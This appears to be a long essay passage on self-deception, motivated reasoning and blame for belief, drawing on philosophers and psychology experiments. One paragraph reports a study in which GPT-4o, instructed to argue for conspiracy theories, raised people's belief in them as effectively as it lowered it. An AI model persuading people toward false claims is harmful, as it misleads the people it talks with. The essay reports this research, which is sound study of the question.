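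The deceiver and the deceived can also be the same person at different times. Suppose a woman wants to miss an unpleasant meeting next month, so she writes the wrong date in her diary, expecting her poor memory to lose the right one. If it works, she has intentionally deceived herself without ever holding contradictory beliefs. This is possible, but the husband's case is very different because he has made no such plan.

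The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks the mistake is to model self-deception on lying to someone else. On his account, a person deceives himself in acquiring a belief if

- the belief is false,
- his wishes bias how he treats the evidence,
- this biased treatment causes the belief, and not through a deviant chain like the one that loosens the climber's grip, and
- the evidence he has supports the opposite better.

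The husband need not have believed in the affair or intended to mislead himself, so neither paradox arises. He wants his wife to be faithful, so the busy season at her office comes to mind easily, and he doesn't ask why she takes her calls outside. In another of Mele's examples, Sid is in love with Roz and takes her refusals to go out with him as a sign that she is playing hard to get. Sid may do several things intentionally, such as going over their conversations, but none in order to deceive himself.

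José Luis Bermúdez objects that this doesn't explain why wishes bias people on some occasions and not others. A driver whose brakes feel soft on a mountain road badly wants them to be working, but he is unlikely to persuade himself that they are. An intention to deceive oneself would explain the difference, because people could have it in some cases and not in others.

Mele answers that people demand more evidence for a belief when they would find wrongly accepting it worse than wrongly rejecting it. The driver may die if he wrongly trusts his brakes, but he loses only an hour if he wrongly distrusts them. The husband may feel that wrongly suspecting his wife would be worse than wrongly trusting her, so he needs strong evidence before he suspects her. Ditto and Lopez observed something similar with the test strip. People don't have to calculate the consequences of each mistake for this to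 happen. Mele's account also applies to jealous people, who come to believe what they don't want to be true. Othello desperately wants Desdemona to be faithful, but if he dreads being fooled even more, a handkerchief may be enough to convince him that she isn't.

Mele's conditions may still be too broad, because they fit people we would call biased rather than self-deceived. A football fan who slightly overrates his team meets them if the team goes on to lose, but he isn't avoiding any unwelcome thought. The husband, however, may change the subject when a friend mentions his wife's new colleague. Some philosophers think such unease is essential to self-deception and shows that he believes she is having an affair. Yet he might only *suspect* an affair, with a credence of perhaps 0.3, which is enough to make the conversation unpleasant. He could then avoid the subject because it hurts, without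 holding contradictory beliefs or planning to change his own mind.

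## How can wishful reasoning be told apart from ordinary reasoning?

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies the researchers had made up. In one, states with the death penalty had fewer murders, and in the other they had more. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was the better research. After reading both, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, and opponents said they opposed it more.

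Most of the students who wanted the death penalty to deter murder already believed that it did. Although the students seem to have judged the studies by whether they liked the results, a supporter might have rejected the unwelcome study either because she disliked its conclusion or because it contradicted something she thought she had good reason to believe. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this as a basic problem for research on motivated reasoning, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

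Most experiments on political bias have this problem. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments in which people judged information that was the same except for the side it favoured. The average correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, or about 6 per cent of the variation. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255), so neither side seems more biased, but these figures don't show how much of the bias comes from what people want.

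### Two readers with no stake in the answer

Suppose Nora and Tom read a study of whether a fertiliser makes tomatoes grow faster. Neither grows tomatoes or cares about the answer. Nora starts with a credence of 0.8 that the fertiliser works, and Tom starts with 0.2. Both think the study is equally likely to be reliable or worthless. A reliable study has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and a worthless one is no better than a coin flip. The study reports that the fertiliser works.

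Nora can now work out how likely it is that the study is reliable. A reliable study would report success 90 per cent of the time if the fertiliser works and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. By her lights, the chance that a reliable study would report success is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A worthless study would report success half the time. She started out thinking the two kinds of study equally likely, so her credence that this one is reliable should now be

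0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) = 0.60.

For Tom, the chance that a reliable study would report success is only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so his credence that the study is reliable should fall to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) = 0.34. She considers the study much more likely to be reliable than he does, even though both read the same study and reasoned perfectly.

This explains why the students in 1979 rated the two studies differently, but not why their views moved further apart. Suppose Nora and Tom then read a second study that seemed just as promising in advance and reports that the fertiliser doesn't work.

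| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the fertiliser works, at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the first study reports success | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| After the second study reports failure | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The studies cancel out, so both readers keep their original beliefs. But a small mistake is enough to widen their disagreement, even though neither of them wants a particular answer to be true. Suppose Nora uses her belief about the fertiliser to rate the studies, at 0.60 and 0.34, and then uses those ratings to update the same belief. This counts her belief twice and raises it to 0.87. If Tom makes the same mistake, his belief falls to 0.13.

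People's beliefs can also move further apart without anyone making a mistake. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes a model by Alan Jern and colleagues in which readers suspect researchers of slanting their results. A study suggesting that the death penalty doesn't work then makes a supporter more confident that researchers are biased against it, and so more confident that it works. Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, objects that the model applies only if people assume that most others disagree with them, when people usually overestimate how many others agree. That seems a fair objection to this model as an account of the students, though some people do suspect researchers in this way.

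Some would say that Nora and Tom are biased anyway, because a study's quality depends on its methods, not its findings. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that no experiment can settle which standard of rationality is right. Part of the disagreement may arise because people are rating different things. A surprising result is some evidence of a hidden flaw, so it can reasonably lower Tom's confidence in the study as a whole. It should not change his opinion of the sample size, which he can see for himself.

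Even if it is reasonable to judge evidence by what one already believes, those beliefs may come from earlier wishful thinking. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that the evidence on how people form views about climate change fits a theory in which citizens want accurate beliefs but differ over which sources are credible. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why citizens trust the sources they do.

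### Measuring beliefs and preferences separately

One approach is to ask people both what they believe and what they want. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) did this in four studies with 4,010 participants. For example, participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then judged the quality of a made-up study of the policy. Some judged the study before they knew its results, and others judged it afterwards. The first group's ratings served as a benchmark because they could not be influenced by whether people liked the results.

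Knowing the results changed people's ratings, and both their preferences and their prior beliefs contributed. The better evidence that preferences matter comes from comparing people who hold the same belief about a policy but differ in whether they support it. The benchmark alone could not have shown this, because Nora also changes her opinion of the tomato study, from 0.5 to 0.60, when she sees its result.

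This comparison depends on measuring beliefs accurately. Suppose two people give the same rating when asked whether a policy works, but the one who supports it is slightly more confident that it does. The analysis will then attribute an effect of her belief to her preference. Hutmacher and colleagues add that people may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it because they believe it, so asking about belief and desire in separate questions may not fully distinguish them.

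Researchers can also keep the evidence the same and change what it is about. *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (2026) compared people who believed in hydroxychloroquine, a discredited treatment for Covid, with people who didn't. Participants read evidence about either hydroxychloroquine or "Drug A". Believers were more likely than non-believers to endorse hydroxychloroquine, but they were also more likely to endorse Drug A and, in a second experiment, a treatment unrelated to Covid.

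Nobody had loyalty to Drug A, so something else about the believers must explain at least part of the difference. They may need less evidence before endorsing any treatment. Loyalty to hydroxychloroquine could still have added to the difference, but without a neutral drug for comparison, loyalty would have seemed to explain all of it.

### Messages that carry no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment that makes prior beliefs irrelevant. One question told participants that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came either from "True News", which was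 always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

Suppose Paul, who supports the Republicans, guesses 60 and thinks the answer is as likely to be above 60 as below it. He should then expect True News and Fake News each to send the message "greater" half the time, so neither message gives him evidence about which source sent it. But if he would like to think that crime rose under Obama, he may be more inclined to trust the message "greater".

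About 1,000 Americans answered questions like this on nine political topics. On average, they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics, and larger among stronger partisans. Their ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later and got similar results.

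Participants earned more, on average, for accurate answers, so they had a reason to be honest. The result depends on their having thought the answer equally likely to be above or below their guess. If Paul privately thought there was a 54.5 per cent chance that the answer was above his guess of 60, and started out thinking the two sources equally likely, it would be rational for him to give "greater" a 54.5 per cent chance of being true and "less" a 45.5 per cent chance, a gap of 9 points without any wishful thinking. Thaler checked for misreported guesses and concluded that they were unlikely to explain his results.

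This is some of the best evidence that political wishes affect judgement, and it suggests that the effect is moderate, but it doesn't show how the effect happens. When Paul reads that the murder rate was higher than he guessed, he may remember news reports about shootings that he hadn't considered before. His wish would then have influenced what he remembered, not how he updated on the evidence in front of him. The two-level theory of Sommer and his colleagues allows wishes to influence memory in this way.

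### Giving people something to hope for

Experimenters can avoid the problem of existing beliefs by giving people a new wish. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, did this with electric shocks. Sixty people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern flash on a screen and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds, a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of a painful shock, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers didn't affect whether they got the shock but did affect their chances of winning money, so they did best by reporting what they saw as accurately as they could.

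Participants identified the pattern correctly about 72 per cent of the time when it was the safe one and 69 per cent when it was the threatening one. In three online experiments, where the threat was a loss of money, the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. The gaps were larger when the pattern was harder to make out. The researchers varied which pattern was threatening, so the gaps can't be due to a general tendency to see one tilt more often than the other. Engelmann and colleagues also report evidence against the possibility that participants gave the safe answer in the hope of preventing the shock.

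The results fit badly with the idea that people balance the comfort of a belief against what they could lose by being wrong, as in the model of Tom and his café. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their bias. Much larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments either. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether a picture contained more red or blue dots. A larger reward did reduce the bias there, but only among those who responded by trying harder and became more accurate. Rewards seem to have helped by getting people to collect better evidence, which made wishful thinking harder.

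In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the bias appeared when participants might lose money but not when they might win some. When they might win, they were, if anything, too pessimistic. Dread may therefore affect judgement in a way that hope does not, so we should be careful about applying these results to politics, where people may hope to be right as much as they dread being wrong.

Debating competitions also give people a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. After learning which side they would argue and having 15 minutes to prepare, debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Before a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of Britons surveyed thought the Schengen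 area, Europe's passport-free zone, did the UK more harm than good.

The two groups gave the same answers on average before they knew their sides. After preparing, they were 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that would help its case. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour only reduced the gap to about 5 points. Offering ten times as much money for accurate answers had no detectable effect on the gap.

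Prior beliefs can't explain this difference, but a wish for the facts to be favourable may not either. The debaters had spent 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this accounted for part of the effect. Someone who has thought of five arguments for a motion and one against it may conclude that the case for it is strong, forgetting that she was only looking for arguments in favour. Her wish to win made her look on one side, but anybody with one-sided evidence could make the same mistake.

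Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side got higher scores, which also gives some support to von Hippel and Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. However, those debaters may already have known more about their side.

### Does paying people for accuracy change their answers?

Some people may give partisan answers in surveys without believing them. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, cites experiments in which small payments for correct answers made strong partisans' answers more moderate. He suggests that people who seem to resist evidence are sometimes only expressing support for their side.

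Other partisan answers are harder to dismiss as insincere. According to Linköping University, researchers asked 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans to judge whether messages about politics, society and science were true, and paid some of them up to $1.50 for each correct answer. Among those who were paid, 66 to 78 per cent of the difference between the two sides remained. Some participants missed out on more than $7 by sticking to answers that suited their politics, so they probably believed those answers.

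Payment can help show whether an answer is sincere, but not why the person believes it. A Democrat who sincerely believes a false story may do so because she wants it to be true, or because it fits everything else she has heard. If payment changes someone's answer, they may have stopped pretending, or they may have thought about the question more carefully, as the people counting dots did.

### Does thinking harder make bias worse?

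Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that people who are good at reasoning can be more biased, because they are better at finding ways to reach the conclusions they want. Their best-known experiment had about 1,100 American participants, some of whom saw the results of a made-up skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

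Only 75 per cent of those who used the cream got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. At a glance, the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number. Most people misread the results, and those who were good with numbers did better than the rest.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers were now much more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics. The gap between liberals and conservatives was largest among the most numerate. Kahan's explanation was that they did the harder calculation only when they disliked the answer that seemed right at first glance.

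Even if this pattern is real, wishes may not explain it. Someone convinced that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a cook has good reason to recheck a cake recipe that calls for a cup of salt. Rechecking helps only people who can do the calculation, so a difference in prior beliefs would also produce the largest gap among the most numerate.

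But the pattern has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues failed to find it in a 2021 replication whose analysis plan they had published in advance. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

Studies of other reasoning skills have found similar results. *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 504 people in Britain, who together rated nearly 5,000 news messages. It measured cognitive reflection, a tendency to question one's first answer, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Any links between these and motivated reasoning were probably small. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to go with slightly less bias than with slightly more.

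*Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) reports two further experiments in which people had to tell others about flawed scientific evidence on controversial topics. People who were better at judging such evidence generally wrote more accurate accounts of it. Their beliefs still biased them, but no more than they biased people who were worse at judging it.

Whether elaborate reasoning strengthens motivated reasoning is not entirely settled. Bence Bago and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it does, and SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a conference talk, set out plans to replicate their study. For now, though, there is little reason to worry that teaching people to reason better will make them more partisan, but also not much sign that it would cure them of bias.

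### Can evidence move committed people?

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. After reading that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion, conservatives became more likely to say that it did. This "backfire effect" became famous, and many people concluded that arguing with committed partisans was pointless.

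Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In experiments published in 2019, they showed more than 10,000 people corrections on 52 issues, choosing divisive ones where a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when they were awkward for their own side.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned people to receive evidence for or against capital punishment, the topic of the 1979 experiment, and did the same for gun control and the minimum wage. People on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction of the evidence they received. In 1979, Lord and his colleagues had relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. A student who has just spent half an hour defending her view may feel more strongly about it without being more confident that it is true.

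These results show that backfire is rare, but it would be a mistake to conclude that wishes have no effect. Someone who wants to keep a belief may still move towards the facts, but less far than she should. It is also common to make the opposite mistake and assume that anyone who keeps her opinion after seeing evidence against it is engaged in motivated reasoning. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* points out that this does not follow. She may have given the evidence its proper weight and still had better evidence on the other side.

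Conspiracy theories seem a harder test, since many psychologists think people believe them because they meet a need, such as feeling in control. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Participants then discussed it with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory. After three rounds, their confidence in the theory had fallen by about 20 per cent on average, and it was still lower two months later. Confidence barely changed in a comparison group that talked to the model about something else.

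The conversations seem to have worked because the model could answer each person's particular reasons. In follow-up research, the conversations stopped working when researchers barred the model from offering factual counterevidence. They worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were not just deferring to a machine. If people believed these theories only because the theories met a need, facts should have had little effect. But most participants still believed their theory to some degree, and a need might help explain why.

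A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues shows that people can respond to arguments without getting closer to the truth. People who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

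### Can good reasoning explain stubbornness?

Many psychologists think the mind updates beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Gershman defends this view against the objection that people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. He replies that evidence always tests a belief together with other assumptions, so a good reasoner may give up one of those assumptions instead of the belief.

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted, given the planets they knew about. Two of them kept Newton's theory and supposed that there was another planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune where they had predicted. Suppose an astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.5 in the assumption that there were no more planets to find. If the observations show that the two can't both be true, then

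new credence in the theory = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.82.

If the two credences were independent, the credence that there were no more planets falls much further, from 0.5 to 0.09, because that assumption was less certain. An astronomer who began with a credence of only 0.5 in Newton's theory should have lowered it to 0.33.

The same reasoning can protect a false belief. One of those astronomers, Urbain Le Verrier, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing there was another planet, which he called Vulcan. He died believing in it, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit. Political partisans can protect their beliefs in the same way by deciding that a newspaper is dishonest. Gershman does not claim that people always reason this well, and he accepts that some reasoning is motivated, but he argues that stubbornness alone is not enough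 to show that someone's reasoning is motivated.

Mandelbaum thinks the evidence is worse for the Bayesian view than this. He describes experiments by Craig Anderson and others in which people formed an opinion about whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Some read invented case histories, and others merely thought about a possible connection. Both groups held on to their first opinion even after the researchers showed them strong evidence for the opposite view.

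Mandelbaum explains this with a "psychological immune system", a mechanism that he and Porot think protects people's sense of who they are. On this view, learning that one was wrong is unpleasant, so people avoid it even when the question is only what makes a good firefighter. Haydar replies that people give too much weight to evidence they have already used to form an opinion, because it comes to mind more easily than new evidence. Her explanation seems better here, since few people's sense of who they are depends on what makes a good firefighter. If she is right, people can be stubborn without wanting a particular answer to be true.

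Mandelbaum's strongest case is a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants read a made-up article reporting the discovery of letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God and that they had stolen his body. Christians who accepted the article as true became more confident that Jesus was the Son of God, while those who dismissed it did not change their view.

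Gershman's planet example can't explain a belief that grows stronger after contrary evidence, because in his formula such evidence always lowers confidence in the belief at least a little. Mandelbaum concludes that anyone who becomes more confident in a claim after accepting evidence against it isn't following Bayes' rule. He is right if the person has gained no other evidence in the meantime. But a Christian who accepted that the letters were real might then have thought hard about her other reasons for faith and found more of them than she expected. She might also have wanted to stand up for her faith, and so told the researchers it was stronger, as Haydar suspects happens in such studies.

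The experiment also compares people who chose whether to accept the article, so those who accepted it may have already differed from the others. If reactions like theirs were common, Wood and Porter should have found at least a few corrections that backfired. A better test would measure people's reasons for a belief, and how much they would bet on something that depends on it, before and after they accept evidence against it. If they became more confident and bet more without having thought of any new reasons, it would be hard to explain their reasoning as Gershman does.

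## Are people responsible for beliefs they did not choose?

Wishful thinking can put other people in danger. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has come through many storms, trusts Providence to protect families in search of a better life, and dismisses his suspicions about its builders as ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

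Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had reached that belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford added that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Some of this guilt is for sending the ship rather than for believing it was safe. Even if his evidence had justified 95 per cent confidence in its safety, he should not have let 200 people board, because a 5 per cent chance of losing them all amounts to ten expected deaths. But suppose he convinces himself in the same way, then cancels the voyage because too few people have bought tickets. He has endangered nobody, yet it still seems fair to criticise him for believing that the ship was safe.

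A hypothetical mother, Ellen, grew up in an isolated community where her parents, her teachers and every book she could find said that fever medicine was poison. When her son falls ill, she withholds the medicine, and he nearly dies. Her belief is as false as the shipowner's, but she is much harder to blame for it.

### Blame and control

Blaming anyone for a belief raises a puzzle, because these claims all seem plausible but cannot all be true:

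1. People are sometimes to blame for what they believe.
2. People are to blame only for what is under their voluntary control.
3. Beliefs are not under voluntary control.

| Philosopher | What he or she rejects |
|---|---|
| William Alston | Duties to believe, and blame for breaking them (claim 1) |
| Richard Feldman | The need for control, where a role brings duties (claim 2) |
| Rik Peels | The need for control, where influence is enough (claim 2) |
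| Pamela Hieronymi | The need for voluntary control over one's own judgements (claim 2) |
| Matthias Steup | The claim that beliefs are involuntary (claim 3) |

Steup thinks a belief is free if it comes from a process that responds to evidence. The shipowner is a difficult case for this view because his belief was at fault for responding too little to the evidence. Steup could answer that the shipowner was able to respond to the evidence but failed to.

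### Clifford's rule and James's reply

Clifford concluded from the shipowner's case that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe anything on insufficient evidence, even if the belief is true. He compared such beliefs to a plague that might spread from one person to the whole town.

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that this rule is too strict for some choices between beliefs. He called a choice a genuine option if it is

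- live, meaning that both possibilities have some appeal to the person,
- forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing, and
- momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse.

The choice between accepting a claim and going without it is forced because there is no third option, whereas someone choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one can stay at home. An invitation to join a polar expedition is a momentous option because another may never come.

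James argued that when the intellect cannot settle a genuine option, a person's "passional nature" may and must settle it. He argued that leaving the question open for fear of error is also a decision based on feeling, and carries the same risk of missing the truth. He was mainly defending religious belief. He did not think people could believe whatever they liked, and pointed out that nobody can will himself to feel certain that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars.

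James can still condemn the shipowner, who could have settled the question by having the ship inspected. The case is harder if no inspection is possible and the sailing season is about to end. The option then seems to meet all of James's conditions, but it would be outrageous for the shipowner to believe the ship is safe because he hopes it is. James's conditions leave out who will suffer if the belief is false. Unlike a polar explorer, who mostly risks his own life, the shipowner risks other people's lives.

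James also thought that most people hold most of their beliefs because others do. He told his audience that they all believed in molecules "for no reasons worthy of the name". He exaggerated, because it is reasonable to trust chemists about molecules. Ellen trusted her parents and teachers in much the same way, so it isn't obvious that her evidence was insufficient. She also had no doubts, whereas Clifford condemned people who protect their childhood beliefs by pushing doubts away.

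### Alston and Feldman on duties to believe

Alston thought it makes no sense to say that anyone has a duty to believe something. A person can have a duty to do something only if she can choose whether to do it. Alston wrote that rules requiring or forbidding beliefs therefore seem to presuppose that people have effective voluntary control over what they believe, and he denied that they do.

A belief can rest on good or bad grounds whether or not anyone chose it, so Alston did not conclude that all beliefs are equally good. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) gives the example of someone who sees that the lights are on and can't help believing it. Her belief is involuntary but clearly justified. Similarly, Alston can say that the shipowner had poor grounds for his belief. He can also blame the shipowner for refusing to have the ship inspected, but not for breaking a duty about what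 to believe.

Alston discussed a case like Ellen's, in which a man has grown up in an isolated tribe where nobody questions its traditions. He thought we could not blame the man for his beliefs, but that they might still rest on inadequate grounds. Similarly, we can decide that Ellen is blameless and still say that she lacks good grounds for thinking the medicine is poison.

Feldman accepts that people lack direct control over their beliefs but thinks they still have duties about what to believe. Some duties come with a role. A teacher ought to explain things clearly, even if he is too bad at teaching to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman thinks everyone has duties of this kind as a believer. For him, performing that role well means believing what one's evidence supports. The shipowner failed to do this, though Ellen may have succeeded.

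However, this does not show that the shipowner is to blame. If the hopeless teacher has done his best, we might replace him without blaming him. Feldman therefore explains how there could be standards for beliefs we do not control, but blame requires something more. His standard is also too easy to meet. Suppose the shipowner keeps every surveyor away from the ship so that he never learns of any reason for doubt. He can then believe exactly what his evidence supports, even though he is to blame for having so little of it.

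### Peels on influence

Peels's theory deals better with the shipowner who keeps surveyors away. Peels agrees that people do not control their beliefs, but thinks they can be responsible for a belief because of what they did, or failed to do, to influence it. The shipowner could have paid for an inspection, and if he had, he would probably not have believed the ship was safe. In principle, Ellen could also have influenced her belief, perhaps by leaving home to study medicine, but she had no reason to think she needed to. Peels thinks ignorance can excuse a person who is not to blame for it.

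The duties involved can be ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a duty to gather evidence and a duty to reflect on it. The duty to gather evidence is plausibly stronger for questions that matter more. Someone may fail to reflect if they know that the sea will probably rise by 0.6 metres this century, and learned years ago that much of the island nation of Tuvalu lies lower than that, but never put the two facts together. Similarly, a shipowner who already has a drawer full of repair bills might need to think about those bills more than he needs to order another survey.

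Levy and Mandelbaum (2014) argue in *The Powers that Bind* that once we know what tends to distort our beliefs, we also have a duty to avoid triggering those tendencies when they would give us unwarranted beliefs. They deny that anyone can believe at will, but point out that people often form beliefs for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same film of a rough football match between their universities, and the Princeton students saw twice as many fouls by Dartmouth's players as the Dartmouth students did. Because the duty depends on knowing about such tendencies, Levy and Mandelbaum warn that reading their chapter will give readers new duties, and that anyone who stops reading to avoid them may be to blame for the resulting ignorance.

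A businessman who knows that people easily believe what saves them money should ask someone with no money at stake. But it is not clear that Peels explains why someone is to blame for the *belief*. Suppose the only surveyor in port is incompetent and would have passed the ship. The shipowner would then have believed she was safe even if he had asked. Peels can blame him for not asking, but seemingly not for the belief, even though he was just as careless about the passengers' safety as before.

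### Hieronymi on judgement

Hieronymi thinks people are answerable for their beliefs simply because a belief embodies the believer's own judgement of what is true. To believe something is to settle a question for oneself, so she thinks it is a mistake to look for some earlier choice. We can ask people for their reasons, and think less of them if the reasons are bad, without finding out whether they chose the belief. People also resent contempt or ingratitude in others without supposing that anyone chose to feel it.

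On this view, the shipowner is responsible because he treated the ship's past voyages and a vague trust in Providence as enough to conclude that 200 people would be safe. He is responsible whether or not a surveyor would have changed his mind. His fault lies in how he reached the belief, since he would have shown great concern for his passengers if he had reached the same belief after a proper inspection.

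Ellen is also answerable for her belief, because it is her own judgement about the medicine. We can ask why she holds it and tell her that she is wrong. But her answer will show that she trusted the people who raised her and was trying to protect her son. So Hieronymi can hold Ellen responsible, in the sense that we can appropriately ask for her reasons, and still deny that she deserves resentment.

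Peels and Hieronymi are partly answering different questions. As Peels says, whether Ellen could reasonably have avoided her mistake depends on what she could have done about it. But if the shipowner's passengers had survived, they would probably have asked him how he could have thought such a ship was safe, which is the kind of question Hieronymi has in mind.

### Should people believe the best of their friends?

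Clifford assumed that morality always supports following the evidence. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested whether ordinary people agree. Each of 839 Americans read one of six stories. In one, Adam hears that police have found cocaine in his childhood friend John's college room. John says the cocaine is not his and asks Adam to believe him, but other students have seen John with drug dealers.

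Participants imagined a perfectly detached AI with all of Adam's information and estimated what probability it would assign to John's innocence. They then said what Adam *ought* to believe.

| Hopeful belief | What the evidence supports | What the person ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% |
| A woman's husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% |
| A stranger is not dangerous, though most young men of his race nearby are in a gang | 30% | 39% |
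| A badly behaved new pupil will behave well tomorrow | 17% | 25% |
| A friend is innocent | 39% | 44% |
| A woman at a medical practice is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% |

The differences were statistically significant for every story except the one about the surgeon. Across all the stories, 53 per cent of participants thought the person ought to be more hopeful than the evidence warranted.

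Optimism about a marriage could be partly self-fulfilling, because it might help the marriage last. But Adam's trust cannot change whether the cocaine was John's, so his case is better evidence that people value charitable beliefs for moral reasons. Still, some participants may have meant only that Adam should *accept* that John is innocent, by standing up for him, whatever Adam privately believes.

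Morality could affect what Adam ought to believe by changing how much evidence he needs. On average, participants put the highest estimate consistent with the evidence at 50 per cent for the AI and 54 per cent for the person in the story. There was no such difference for the lowest estimate. They seem to have thought that a friend may require more evidence of guilt than a stranger would. Loyalty is not evidence that John is innocent, so on Hieronymi's account Adam cannot settle whether John is guilty by appealing to it. But he can let loyalty affect how much evidence he demands before he believes John is guilty.

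This idea does not help the shipowner. If people need more evidence when a false belief would do more harm, he needed unusually good evidence that the ship was safe.

About 17 per cent of participants recommended a belief outside the range they had just called consistent with the evidence. They apparently thought the belief's moral value could justify it directly.

In a second experiment, with 1,021 people, Cusimano and Lombrozo compared Adam with Jasmine, a former friend of John's who had the same information. When both believed John was innocent, Adam did so out of loyalty and Jasmine because she disliked the thought of anyone taking drugs. Across four such stories, participants rated the hopeful belief as more justified and permissible when it came from loyalty (5.02 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when it came from mere preference (4.34). Yet they generally rated beliefs that followed the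 evidence higher than hopeful ones, so most of them had not abandoned Clifford's standard altogether.

### People who admit their own bias

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* that people who reason towards a conclusion they want do not always think they are being objective. Kunda and many other psychologists have assumed that they do.

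In two initial studies, 347 people rated their evidence for claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will", and how far believing each claim would make them better or more helpful people. When participants said their evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it only 17 per cent of the time. But when such a claim was in the top fifth for moral benefit, they believed it 43 per cent of the time and generally felt justified. Beliefs that would make life easier or make the believer more popular showed no such pattern once the researchers took moral benefit into account.

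However, the researchers counted evidence as not favouring a claim even when participants thought it was evenly balanced, so some of these believers may have been doing what James recommended rather than going against their evidence.

The next experiment tested whether people notice moral concerns affecting their judgment as they evaluate new evidence. Some philosophers think that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, for example if it relies on statistics about that person's race. Cusimano and Lombrozo had 1,070 people read about one of two similar studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. One found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers, and the other found no difference. Half of the participants rated the study's quality after learning its results, and half rated it knowing only its methods and aims.

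Learning the results lowered the average rating from 3.84 to 3.49 out of 7 for the study that found a racial difference, but barely affected the rating of the other study. Prior beliefs do not easily explain this, because people in a separate pilot study tended to guess, without much confidence, that Black customers tipped less.

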